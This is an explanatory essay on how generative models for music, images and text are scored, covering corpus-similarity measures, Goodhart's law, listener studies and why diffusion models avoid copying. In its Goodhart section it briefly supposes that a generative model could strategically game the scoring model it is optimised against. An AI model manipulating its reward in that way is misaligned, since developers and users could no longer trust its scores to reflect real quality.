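# Evaluating creative generative models when measures such as corpus similarity diverge from expressive goals

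## What does it mean for a measure to drift from a creative aim?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from a large collection of existing works, the corpus, and produce new music, images or text. To compare models, developers need to score their output, but asking people to do this is slow and expensive. Most evaluation therefore uses proxy measures, which are easy to compute and stand in for something harder to measure. One proxy is how close the output is to the corpus. Another is how far it is from the corpus, taken as a sign of originality, and a third is the rating it gets from a second model trained on human choices. A measure drifts from a creative aim when its value rises, or stays high, while the work does less of what its maker or audience wanted.

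Suppose a composer needs fifteen seconds of frightening piano music and can use either of two models. One has more capacity to absorb its corpus and writes smoother, more coherent phrases, so it is better by the usual standards. *Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021) made roughly this comparison. The more coherent model was better at conveying happiness, sadness, curiosity and conflict, but the less coherent one was better at conveying fear. The models' design may not explain this result, because they were trained on different corpora and the weaker model learned from more dramatic playing. Even so, a composer who chose the more coherent model would have ended up with steady, pleasant music instead of frightening music.

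### What the models learn to do

A model that writes music or text adds one note, word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation and picks one, usually with some randomness. During training, developers run works from the corpus through the model and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. The probability of a whole work is the product of the probabilities at each step, and training raises it across the corpus as a whole. If a certain chord resolves gently nine times out of ten in the corpus, a well-trained model will resolve it gently about as often, even for a composer who wants a shock, unless the prompt or interface steers it elsewhere. Most image generators instead learn to restore corpus images that developers have overlaid with random noise, so they are also trained to match the corpus.

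Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to its corpus. Louie and colleagues point out that it is a poor guide to the quality of a model's output and an unreliable way to compare models of different types, although most models that generate output step by step are trained on it. Training these models therefore already relies on a proxy, before anyone evaluates their output.

Many measures of corpus similarity, which score how closely generated works resemble a corpus, are based on distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces from an image, a recording or a paragraph. Which works get similar embeddings depends on what the network was trained to do. For images, researchers have often used a classifier trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This training rewards the network for detecting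 that a picture contains a dog, but not for detecting that the dog looks menacing.

A reward model is a network that scores outputs, usually trained on human choices. Its developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give that one a higher score. They can then use the scores to rank finished works or as the target for training the generator further. An LLM judge usually gets no special training. Someone asks a general-purpose large language model to rate a story or to choose between two.

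### Creativity, typicality and quality

The composer's wish for fear is an expressive goal, meaning something a maker or an audience wants a work to convey, evoke or do. Meeting such a goal is different from having general appeal. In *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) distinguish a listener's emotional response to music from liking it and from finding it beautiful or coherent. A passage may frighten people without their liking it or finding it beautiful or coherent. They also stress that a generative system usually has no single correct output to compare against. A distorted synthesiser sound may be a defect in one recording and what the producer wanted in another, and it is impossible to tell which from the signal alone.

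Most researchers start from what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is both original and effective. The psychologist Morris Stein gave an early version in 1953. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out its history in a 2012 article, which Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes as the most cited in the Creativity Research Journal. Requiring effectiveness rules out what Immanuel Kant called "original nonsense". A meaningless string of letters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains, can be new and still worthless. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a condition. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and takes "valuable" to cover qualities as different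 as usefulness, beauty, simplicity and rich complexity.

That breadth makes measurement hard, because philosophers disagree about what the value consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispute. Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be an effective means to its intended end, while Berys Gaut requires that it be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject both conditions, arguing that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. Livingston's and Gaut's readings matter most for scoring a model's output, since they can give opposite results for the same work. For example, a lyrical, well-made piano phrase is good of its kind but useless as music for the moment when the killer appears.

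Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, predicted that AI would have less difficulty generating new ideas than automating their evaluation. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, left the evaluation to people, who rate each output from 0 to 1 on typicality (how far it is an example of the intended kind) and quality (how good an example it is). Researchers had already tested JAPE, a program that composes punning riddles, by asking the matching questions of whether each output was a joke and how funny it was.

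Ritchie supplements the two ratings with the inspiring set, the known examples that guided the program's construction. For a present-day model, the training corpus serves as the inspiring set. An output can then be novel because it is untypical of its genre, or merely because it is absent from the inspiring set, like a new riddle that follows an old pattern.

Ritchie derives eighteen criteria from these ingredients, most of them proportions. In an invented example, a program writes 100 poems, and readers rate 80 as typical and 20 as untypical. Eight of the typical poems (10 per cent) and 10 of the untypical ones (50 per cent) are good. A developer who followed a score that rewarded typicality would favour the weaker group. Ritchie nevertheless had reason to count typicality as an achievement, because programs in 2007 could not reliably write anything that readers would accept as a poem. Language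 models now do so on request, which makes a high typicality rating less informative.

Corpus similarity is a rough, automatic approximation of typicality. An output can be close to the corpus because it fits the genre or because it copies a work in it, and a single distance may not distinguish the two. Corpus similarity also doesn't measure the quality of the work or how well it serves the composer's particular purpose, except where these happen to correlate with resemblance to the corpus.

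### Goodhart's law

Sometimes a proxy tracks a creative aim well until someone uses it as a target. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which dealt with the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes.

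*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that explain why a measure can drift from its goal. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which the statistical relationship between the true goal, G, and its proxy, M, collapses because of optimisation.

The regressional form requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, and a developer generates a thousand melodies and keeps the one with the highest score for sadness. That melody is probably sadder than most, but its error probably also raised its score. If sadness and error both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, the best estimate of a melody's true sadness is half its score. The correlation between score and sadness is 0.71 over all melodies but falls to about 0.3 within the top one per cent, even if nobody games the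 measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that this is the easiest form to overcome, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable. These positions are compatible because discounting corrects the estimate for the winning melody but cannot recover a sadder one whose error lowered its rank.

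How much harm such selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if enormous errors are more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the highest-scoring items. A scoring model that is slightly wrong about most pictures and wildly wrong about a few could behave like this. The more pictures a developer generates before choosing the one with the highest score, the more likely that picture is to be one the model has badly misjudged.

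In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the work beyond the range where the measure tracked the aim. Viewers may rate ordinary photographs more highly when the colour is richer, but a generator pushed to maximise colour produces garish images unlike any those viewers rated. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may have been a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register. *Embedded Agency* observes that "typical" outputs avoid the problem, but this safeguard is awkward for art because the maker is often trying to get away from the typical.

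The causal form arises when somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, believing that this will achieve the goal. A story generator told to add sensory detail, because admired stories have plenty of it, can do so without the close observation that produced the detail in those stories. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar case from question answering. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers with that model then yields longer ones that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant limit the causal form to interventions that change how results are produced, and would class mere selection among finished answers as regressional or extremal.

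Adversarial effects require a second party with aims of its own. If a streaming service uses a scoring model to fill a playlist, musicians who want to be on it will learn which openings score well and attach them to songs that do not suit the playlist. The generative model can in principle be that second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their scores strategically, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

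### Scores that were never valid and scores that decay

Goodhart's law assumes a relationship between a score and a goal that optimisation can break. Some scores in creative evaluation never had that relationship, and blaming the law for their failures hides the simpler problem that they lacked validity from the start. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure.

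Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by language models, and compared the ratings with several automatic scores. One of these scores, Creativity Index, measures how little a text derives from existing writing. Its rank correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07, where 1 means that both put the stories in the same order and 0 means no relation. Nothing in the experiment had pushed the stories towards high values of the index, so optimisation is not a plausible explanation for the low correlation. Disagreement among readers would also lower the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an LLM judge's creativity ratings agreed weakly but statistically significantly with the same readers' ratings of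 the human-written stories.

Validity can also hold for one purpose and fail for another. Louie and colleagues found that the pieces that better conveyed happiness, sadness and curiosity were also the ones listeners found more musical. For fear and conflict, listeners preferred some pieces for how they conveyed the feeling but had no preference about musicality. A developer who checked a musicality score against cheerful commissions would be right to call it valid for those, but it would fail for a horror film.

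A score can also start out valid and then decay. It agrees with people about works made without regard to it, but stops agreeing once developers train or select works to raise it. The same score can have both faults. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences supporting each answer, a field far from art but just as dependent on automatic scores. Across ten systems submitted to a public leaderboard, they found that the scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations. The scores also became less informative the more often developers used them.

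To tell the two faults apart, a developer can compare the score with human ratings on two sets of works, one optimised for the score and one not. Both sets should span a similar range of scores, because keeping only the top scorers weakens the correlation by itself, as with the sad melodies. If the score doesn't track the ratings on the unoptimised works, using it more sparingly will not help, and the developer needs another measure. If it fails only on the optimised works, it may still be useful for comparing models that were not trained on it, or as a target for limited optimisation.

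## How is similarity to a corpus scored, and do people agree with the scores?

There are several ways to score similarity to a corpus. Likelihood measures how well a model predicts existing works. The Fréchet distance compares a set of generated works with a set of existing ones, and a style grade compares a single piece with a composer's habits. Their usefulness depends first on whether they agree with people about works that nobody has optimised for the score. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for music, and found that agreement depends heavily on how they set up the score.

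### Likelihood and perplexity

To find out how well a melody model has learned its corpus, a researcher holds some melodies back from training and looks up the probability the model gives to each of their notes. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the melody. Longer melodies have smaller products, so researchers usually report perplexity, which corrects for length:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

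Here p₁ is the probability of the first note, p₂ that of the second, and n is the number of notes. Suppose a model gives the four notes of a melody probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely notes. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexities can be compared fairly only between models that divide works into the same units, because predicting the next word is harder than predicting the next letter.

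This calculation doesn't use the melodies that the model writes, so a model can score well and still write bad ones. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this with a combined image model that uses an excellent model 1 per cent of the time and produces random noise the other 99 per cent. Almost all of its output is worthless. But it still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so the natural logarithm of the likelihood falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. The log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands, even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. In a melody of 1,000 notes, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by less than half a per cent.

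The opposite case is a model that stores its training images and returns one at random. Its pictures look perfect, but it gives almost no probability to any image it has not stored, so its likelihood on unseen images is very low.

These models are deliberately artificial, and likelihood may be more informative about real ones. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people more often mistook the output of higher-likelihood models for pieces of real photographs. Those pieces were small, however, and all the models had been trained to maximise likelihood. Across a wider range of models, likelihood-based measures often fail to correlate with human judgements of quality, according to *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (2024). Computing the likelihood is also impractical for many popular models.

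Another problem arises when a model is too simple for its corpus. A corpus might contain slow laments and fast dances, while the model can represent only one typical tempo and a spread around it. Maximising likelihood makes the model cover both groups, because likelihood drops sharply if a real piece is given almost no probability. The model therefore also generates many pieces at middling tempos that occur nowhere in the corpus. Theis and colleagues got this result when they fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to clustered data. With two other measures of distance, the same model fitted one cluster and left out the rest. A composer might well prefer a model that writes convincing laments and no dances, although it summarises the corpus less well.

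Researchers have also tried to estimate likelihood from a model's output. One method, the Parzen window estimate, places a small bell curve around each generated image and calculates how probable the combined curves make held-out real images. When Theis and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits, a crude method that only groups similar digits and returns the average of each group scored 313, better than the 243 for samples of real handwriting.

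### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance ignores the model's probabilities and uses its output. A researcher collects a few thousand generated works and a few thousand existing ones, called the reference set, and runs them all through the same network to get an embedding for each. The next step reduces each set to two summaries. The mean, μ, is the average embedding. The covariance, Σ, records how widely each number in the embedding varies across the set and which numbers vary together. The distance is then

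‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where 1 marks the reference set and 2 the generated set. The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. The second part measures how much the covariances differ: Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the power of ½ is a matrix square root. FID applies this formula to images, with embeddings of 2,048 numbers from an ImageNet classifier called Inception-v3. FAD applies it to audio, usually with embeddings from VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. Lower values mean that the two sets are closer.

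If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

In this version, a model can get a perfect score without matching the corpus's distribution. Suppose the number measures how agitated a piece of music is, and the corpus follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that produces half its pieces at exactly −1 and half at exactly +1 has the same mean and standard deviation. It gets a perfect score of 0, although it never produces anything between those values or beyond them. A program that returns random pieces from its training set also scores close to 0, so the distance does not detect copying.

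The score can also be the same for faults that a musician would want to distinguish. A model with the right average but half the spread of the corpus scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and so does a model with the right spread whose pieces are all 0.5 too agitated. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which fault the model has. A model that does what the composer of frightening music asked scores much worse. If its pieces average 2 on the scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, its distance from the corpus is 4.25, 17 times that of either faulty model. A reference set of frightening music would remove the penalty, but somebody has to choose that set with the purpose in mind.

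Estimating the distance from samples also adds error. Two random samples from the same corpus differ a little in mean and spread, and because the formula squares these differences, they add to the distance. A model tested on few works can therefore look worse than an equally good model tested on many. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, advise readers to distrust any ranking by such distances that omits the embedding network, the reference set or the number of clips. Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, describe a correction that extrapolates the distance to an infinitely large set.

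The choice of network matters because the distance can reflect only what the embeddings contain. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, recreated an experiment with two sets of damaged video clips. In one, each clip had the same motion blur throughout. In the other, equally severe blur changed from frame to frame, which caused a flicker that viewers would notice. With embeddings from a network trained to recognise human actions, the flickering set was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as far from the real videos as the steady set. With a different network's embeddings, it was 2.8 to 3.6 times as far.

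Some newer measures, such as the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), compare works in pairs instead of summarizing them by mean and covariance. KAD adds the average similarity between two generated works to the average similarity between two existing works, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated work and an existing one. With a suitable definition of similarity, it would detect the model that writes only at −1 and +1. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the estimate also avoids the Fréchet distance's bias on small samples, though it remains noisy. KAD still gives copies a low distance and still depends on the embeddings.

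### A grade for imitation Bach

Embeddings make these distances hard to interpret, because a poor score does not reveal what is wrong with the music. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bach or Mock?*, built a score that does. It grades chorales, short hymn settings for four voices, by how closely they follow the habits of J. S. Bach. The program counts features that musicians have names for, makes a histogram of each, and compares it with the corresponding histogram for Bach's chorales:

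grade = sum over features of (weight × Wasserstein distance from Bach)

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose a tenth of a chorale's notes are quavers that would have to be crotchets to match Bach's proportions, and everything else matches. The two note lengths differ by half a crotchet, so the rhythm distance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

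The features cover pitch, note lengths, chord types, repeated passages, and the melodic steps and leaps in each of the four voices. Another feature covers parallel fifths and octaves, where two voices move together at a fixed interval. Students of this style learn to avoid these part-writing errors. The weight for these errors is the chorale's number of errors per note divided by Bach's, so a chorale with many of them gets a much worse grade. Every other feature has a weight of 1.

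Fang and colleagues graded Bach's chorales and the output of a model trained on 351 of them, with lower grades being better. The median grade was 4.91 for Bach and 8.94 for the generated chorales, which were worse on every feature. The difference was slight for rhythm (0.26 for the generated chorales, 0.23 for Bach) and large for part-writing errors (2.16 and 0). One generated chorale got a grade of 26.0 because it contained six parallel errors and a long run of repeated notes in the alto. A developer can find these faults in the grade's breakdown and act on them, whereas a FAD value would not identify them.

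To compare the grade with human judgement, the researchers played three pairs of chorales to 36 people and asked which chorale in each pair was by Bach. Choosing the one with the better grade was right 92.6 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for the experts. But there were only five experts, who gave 13 correct answers out of 15, and one more would have raised their score to 93.3 per cent. The test supports the claim that the grade can separate Bach from this model's imitations about as well as a few trained listeners can, but it is too small to show that the grade is better.

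The listening test also leaves open whether the grade measures quality. Listeners could recognise Bach from any reliable difference between the two groups, such as frequent parallel fifths in the imitations. Nobody asked them which chorale they found more beautiful or moving, or how they would rank two imitations. A piece whose histograms all matched Bach's averages would score 0, far better than the typical Bach chorale at 4.91. Bach's individual pieces depart from his average, presumably often for good reasons, such as the words of the hymn, so pushing the grade towards 0 would favour music more average than Bach's. The grade is therefore more useful for detecting blunders than for choosing the best of several competent chorales.

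### How listeners rank music generators

FAD began as a measure of damage to recordings. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the original paper tested it on deliberately distorted music, where it matched human ratings better than older measures of the audio signal did. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) also found some agreement between embedding distances and listening tests of compressed speech and music, although its strength varied with the network that supplied the embeddings. In these tests, a good copy is one that sounds like the undamaged original. A newly generated piece has no original, so agreement on compressed audio does not show that the distance will match people's preferences among compositions.

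In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree with the scores. They generated music from written prompts with seven openly available systems and paid online workers to compare 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of systems. The workers said which clip had better sound quality, or fidelity, and separately which was more musical. The researchers pooled the answers into one ranking of the seven systems and released the data as MusicPrefs.

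Seven systems form 21 pairs, and a score can put each pair in the listeners' order or in the opposite one. The Kendall correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total. For FAD it was 0.14, so 12 pairs were in the listeners' order and 9 were not. Ordering each pair at random would match the listeners' order for 10.5 pairs on average.

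The same researchers proposed a replacement, the MAUVE Audio Divergence, or MAD. It uses embeddings from MERT, a network trained on music recordings without human labels. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings of generated and existing music into groups, and MAD measures how much the two sets differ in their distribution across those groups. If a tenth of the corpus falls into some group and none of the generated music does, the divergence rises, even when the means and covariances of the two sets match. MAD would therefore detect the missing middle in the example of the model that writes only at −1 and +1.

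Huang and colleagues chose this design before looking at the listeners' answers, by testing scores on music they had deliberately damaged. They added noise, altered pitches and timing at random, shortened the stretch of music a generator could take into account, and cut the variety of prompts. For each kind of damage, they made 11 sets of 5,000 clips, each worse than the last, and checked whether the scores put the sets in the right order. The average correlation was 0.84 for MAD and 0.49 for the usual form of FAD. The Fréchet distance's average correlation across six embedding networks was 0.91 for added noise but only 0.44 for wrong notes and rhythms.

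MAD's correlation with the listeners' ranking was 0.62, and it put 17 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the listeners did. The two rankings differ only in where they place Stable Audio Open, which is first under MAD and fifth among listeners. This is a clear improvement on FAD, but the evidence is weak. Huang and colleagues call the correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only seven systems, moving one of them in the ranking can change the correlation considerably.

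The listeners' rankings by fidelity and by musicality agree on only 16 of the 21 pairs, so no single score could match both. MAD matches the fidelity ranking on 16 pairs and the musicality ranking on 15. The researchers hid the prompts from the listeners so that a clip's match to its description would not influence their choices. This was sensible for testing FAD and MAD, since neither uses the prompt, but it meant the listeners could not judge whether a clip conveyed what somebody had asked for. Agreement with MusicPrefs is therefore evidence about general appeal but little evidence about expressive goals.

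Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, ran a larger survey at ETH Zurich. They generated 6,000 tracks with 12 models, including the commercial services Suno and Udio, and collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. Half the questions asked which of two ten-second clips the person preferred. The researchers then computed FAD with five sets of embeddings. One set came from a version of CLAP, a network trained to match recordings with written descriptions. This version was trained partly on music, and FAD computed with it agreed well with the listeners, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 based on the published scores. With VGGish embeddings, the correlation was about 0.48, which could easily be chance with 12 systems.

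Counting pairs of systems makes the two studies easier to compare. The Zurich study has 65 usable pairs, because two of its models tied.

| Study | Score | Pairs in the listeners' order |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | FAD with VGGish | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Huang and colleagues | FAD with CLAP | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Huang and colleagues | MAD | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | FAD with VGGish | 42 of 65 (65%) |
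| Grötschla and colleagues | FAD with EnCodec, an audio compressor | 42 of 65 (65%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | FAD with PANN, a sound classifier | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | FAD with CLAP, general audio | 51 of 65 (78%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | FAD with CLAP, partly music | 56 of 65 (86%) |

The formula is the same in every row except MAD's, so changing the embeddings alone moved the agreement in Zurich from 65 to 86 per cent. In MusicPrefs, however, CLAP did no better than VGGish. One possible reason is that the Zurich study included Suno and Udio, which listeners clearly preferred and which are easy to separate from the other systems. CLAP's rank correlation is still about 0.70 without them, so they seem to be only part of the explanation. The studies also used different reference sets, and the Zurich team drew its prompts from the tags of its reference set,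 so the generated and reference music had similar subjects. Neither study varied these factors one at a time against its listeners' answers, so a developer cannot assume that a high correlation in one study will hold for new systems and a new corpus.

The Zurich listeners also preferred Suno's and Udio's clips to those from the reference set, which contained real recordings. Any distance to a corpus, however good the embedding, gives its best score to output that matches the corpus. If people prefer some generated clips to the corpus, making those clips more like it could improve the score but make people like them less. The finding concerns one collection of recordings, cut to the ten seconds with the most energy, so it does not show that people prefer Suno to recorded music in general.

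Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, found a similar conflict between automatic scores. They compared five systems with MusicCaps, a collection of recordings that researchers often use as a reference set. MAD and KAD both placed MusicGen-Large closest to the recordings. A predictor trained on people's aesthetic ratings gave JASCO the highest marks for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, and rated the real recordings below several of the generators. Removing the recordings labelled as low quality hardly changed this. However, JASCO had an advantage because it also received drum tracks and chord progressions as input, and the predictor is a weak substitute for listeners' judgements. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on MusicPrefs, even its best scale picked the clip that people found more musical only 62 per cent of the time.

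A predictor can agree closely with people when its developers train and test it on ratings from the same collection. In *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) trained a network on experts' ratings of clips from 31 systems and tested it on held-out clips. The rank correlation between its scores and the experts' ratings was 0.957 for whole systems and 0.838 for individual clips, which FAD cannot score.

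Such a score predicts opinion directly instead of measuring corpus similarity, but it often fails to register large changes in pitch or tempo. Zhu and colleagues damaged good clips to see whether the predicted rating would fall. It nearly always fell after heavy noise or compression. After severe changes of pitch or tempo, it fell only 51 and 58 per cent of the time respectively, which is close to chance. That may be reasonable for a measure of general quality, since a song can be just as good in another key, but a composer who needs slow, heavy dread may care mostly about tempo.

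FAD remains a standard measure despite these results. However, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) describes listening tests as the main way to validate quality, because automatic scores miss musicality and emotional impact, though researchers run these tests in widely different ways.

### When better pictures get a worse FID

For images, the conflict can go beyond weak agreement, with FID getting worse as individual pictures get better. In October 2026, Lee and Kim studied this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator that turns random noise into a picture in steps. They increased the number of steps from 15 to 50, which reduces the numerical error in each picture, and compared the results with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The average rating from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human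 preferences, rose. FID rose too, although a higher FID is supposed to mean a worse generator. Both also rose when the researchers strengthened the setting that makes pictures follow their prompts. Images can be optimised to fool FID, but this conflict came from ordinary settings that users adjust to get better pictures.

To find the cause, Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance (FID) into contributions from different directions in the embedding space. The FID equals the average squared distance that embeddings would travel if the reference set's bell-shaped distribution were moved onto the generated set's as efficiently as possible. Each squared distance is the sum of the squared movements along perpendicular directions, so the FID can be divided among those directions. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 per cent of the FID at 50 steps and about two thirds of the increase between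 15 and 50 steps.

To find out what that direction meant, the researchers wrote descriptions of 24 pairs of opposites, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and used another network to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each side. The difference between the average embeddings of the two groups gave a direction for each pair. The direction behind the rise in FID was most similar to the one they call composition simplicity. With more steps, the generated pictures moved further towards simple images of one subject, while COCO consists largely of busy scenes. The label is approximate, because the simplicity direction alone accounts for only about two fifths of the increase. However, a second embedding network gave a similar main direction.

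Whether this shift raises or lowers FID depends on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied the number of steps in the same way with six sets of images. As the ImageReward ratings rose, FID got worse on COCO, ImageNet and another set of captioned photographs, improved on two sets of faces, and hardly changed on a sixth set chosen for its aesthetic quality. Extra steps changed the average picture in a similar way in all six comparisons, and that change moved the generated set closer to the reference faces but further from the everyday scenes.

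Reference sets also differ in variety. Faces produce tightly packed embeddings, while a collection of kitchens, streets and animals produces scattered ones. Lee and Pak found that FID tracked how closely individual pictures resembled real ones on the face sets, but on the varied sets it more closely tracked how much of the real photographs' variety the generated pictures covered. On a varied set, a generator whose pictures are individually cleaner but less varied as a whole can therefore score worse. Replacing the embedding network, or replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance like KAD's, did not remove the dependence on the reference set. Lee and Pak advise using FID with concentrated sets such as faces, and otherwise reporting how scattered the reference set is alongside the score.

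Neither paper asked people to rate the pictures, so they show only a conflict between two automatic scores. In *BAFIS* (2026), a comparison of recent image generators, rankings based on human votes also contradicted FID. But ImageReward may be biased, and a bias toward uncluttered pictures would be enough to produce part of the reversal. Suppose an illustrator asks for a crowded market and gets one attractive fruit stall. ImageReward might rate the picture highly, and the rise in FID would reflect a real failure. If the illustrator had asked for the stall, the same rise would penalize a picture that met the request.

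## When does imitating a corpus serve the work, and when does it work against it?

Suppose researchers repaired every fault in these scores, so that a low distance always meant close resemblance to the corpus. Developers would still have to decide whether resemblance is worth aiming for. The argument that it isn't has four premises:

1. A model that fits its corpus perfectly reproduces it.
2. The most typical works are rarely the most valued.
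3. Someone with a rare expressive need wants a kind of work that the corpus hardly contains.
4. New styles change the standard by which people judge them, so older works cannot supply that standard.

If all four hold, pushing a model closer to its corpus must eventually make it less useful to artists. But each needs qualifying, mostly because somebody has to choose the corpus, and imitating a well-chosen one can be the most direct way to get what the maker wants.

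### Does a perfect fit copy the corpus?

Diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise, show what a perfect fit would do. At each step, the model changes a noisy picture slightly. The ideal change, according to the training objective, moves the picture towards a weighted average of the training images. Each image's weight is the probability that the noisy picture came from it. Take a corpus of two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1). If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the pixel's current value is x, the weight of white is

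1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²))

At x = 0.2, the weight of white rises from 65 per cent to 92 per cent as σ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The pixel also moves towards white as σ falls, which raises the weight further. By the end, the weight is almost 100 per cent and the pixel is white.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude that a diffusion model that met its objective exactly could only return training images. Anything new in its output must come from a failure to meet the objective, and they set out to explain why that failure produces sensible pictures instead of rubbish.

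Kamb and Ganguli's explanation concerns convolutional networks, a common design with two built-in constraints. The first is locality, meaning that the change the network makes to each pixel depends only on a small window around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the picture shifts the changes with it. They worked out the best change a network could make under these constraints. With equivariance alone, it would return training images moved up, down or sideways. With locality alone, distant parts of a picture could match different training images. With both, each patch can come from any position in any training image, and the result is a mosaic of patches that are consistent with their neighbours.

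Their simplest example is a corpus of one all-black and one all-white image. A model that met its objective exactly would produce only those two pictures. A local model with a window of three by three pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the window around it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each window share the central pixel's colour. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with picture size.

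The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli tested this on four collections of small images. They measured how the window shrinks during generation in trained networks, then gave their equations and the networks the same starting noise. For the best-predicted network on each collection, the median r² between prediction and output was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The equations also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. The limited window that makes new pictures possible also causes these errors. Late in the process it is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

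Many image generators add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one small model with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for equations that assume pure copying. Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that it comes from the statistics of the images, and *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) also attributes it mainly to correlations in the training data, not to the network.

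Another explanation does not depend on a particular network. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, found that models start to generate good images before they start to memorise. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. They consider it largely settled that big models avoid copying because developers stop training long before memorisation begins.

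All these explanations accept the premise that an exact fit to a finite corpus copies it. But the premise does not apply to the wider range of possible works from which the corpus is drawn, because a model can fit that range without copying the corpus. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes how two diffusion models trained on entirely separate sets of images converge to the same model if each set is large enough. They could not do this if each were copying its own images.

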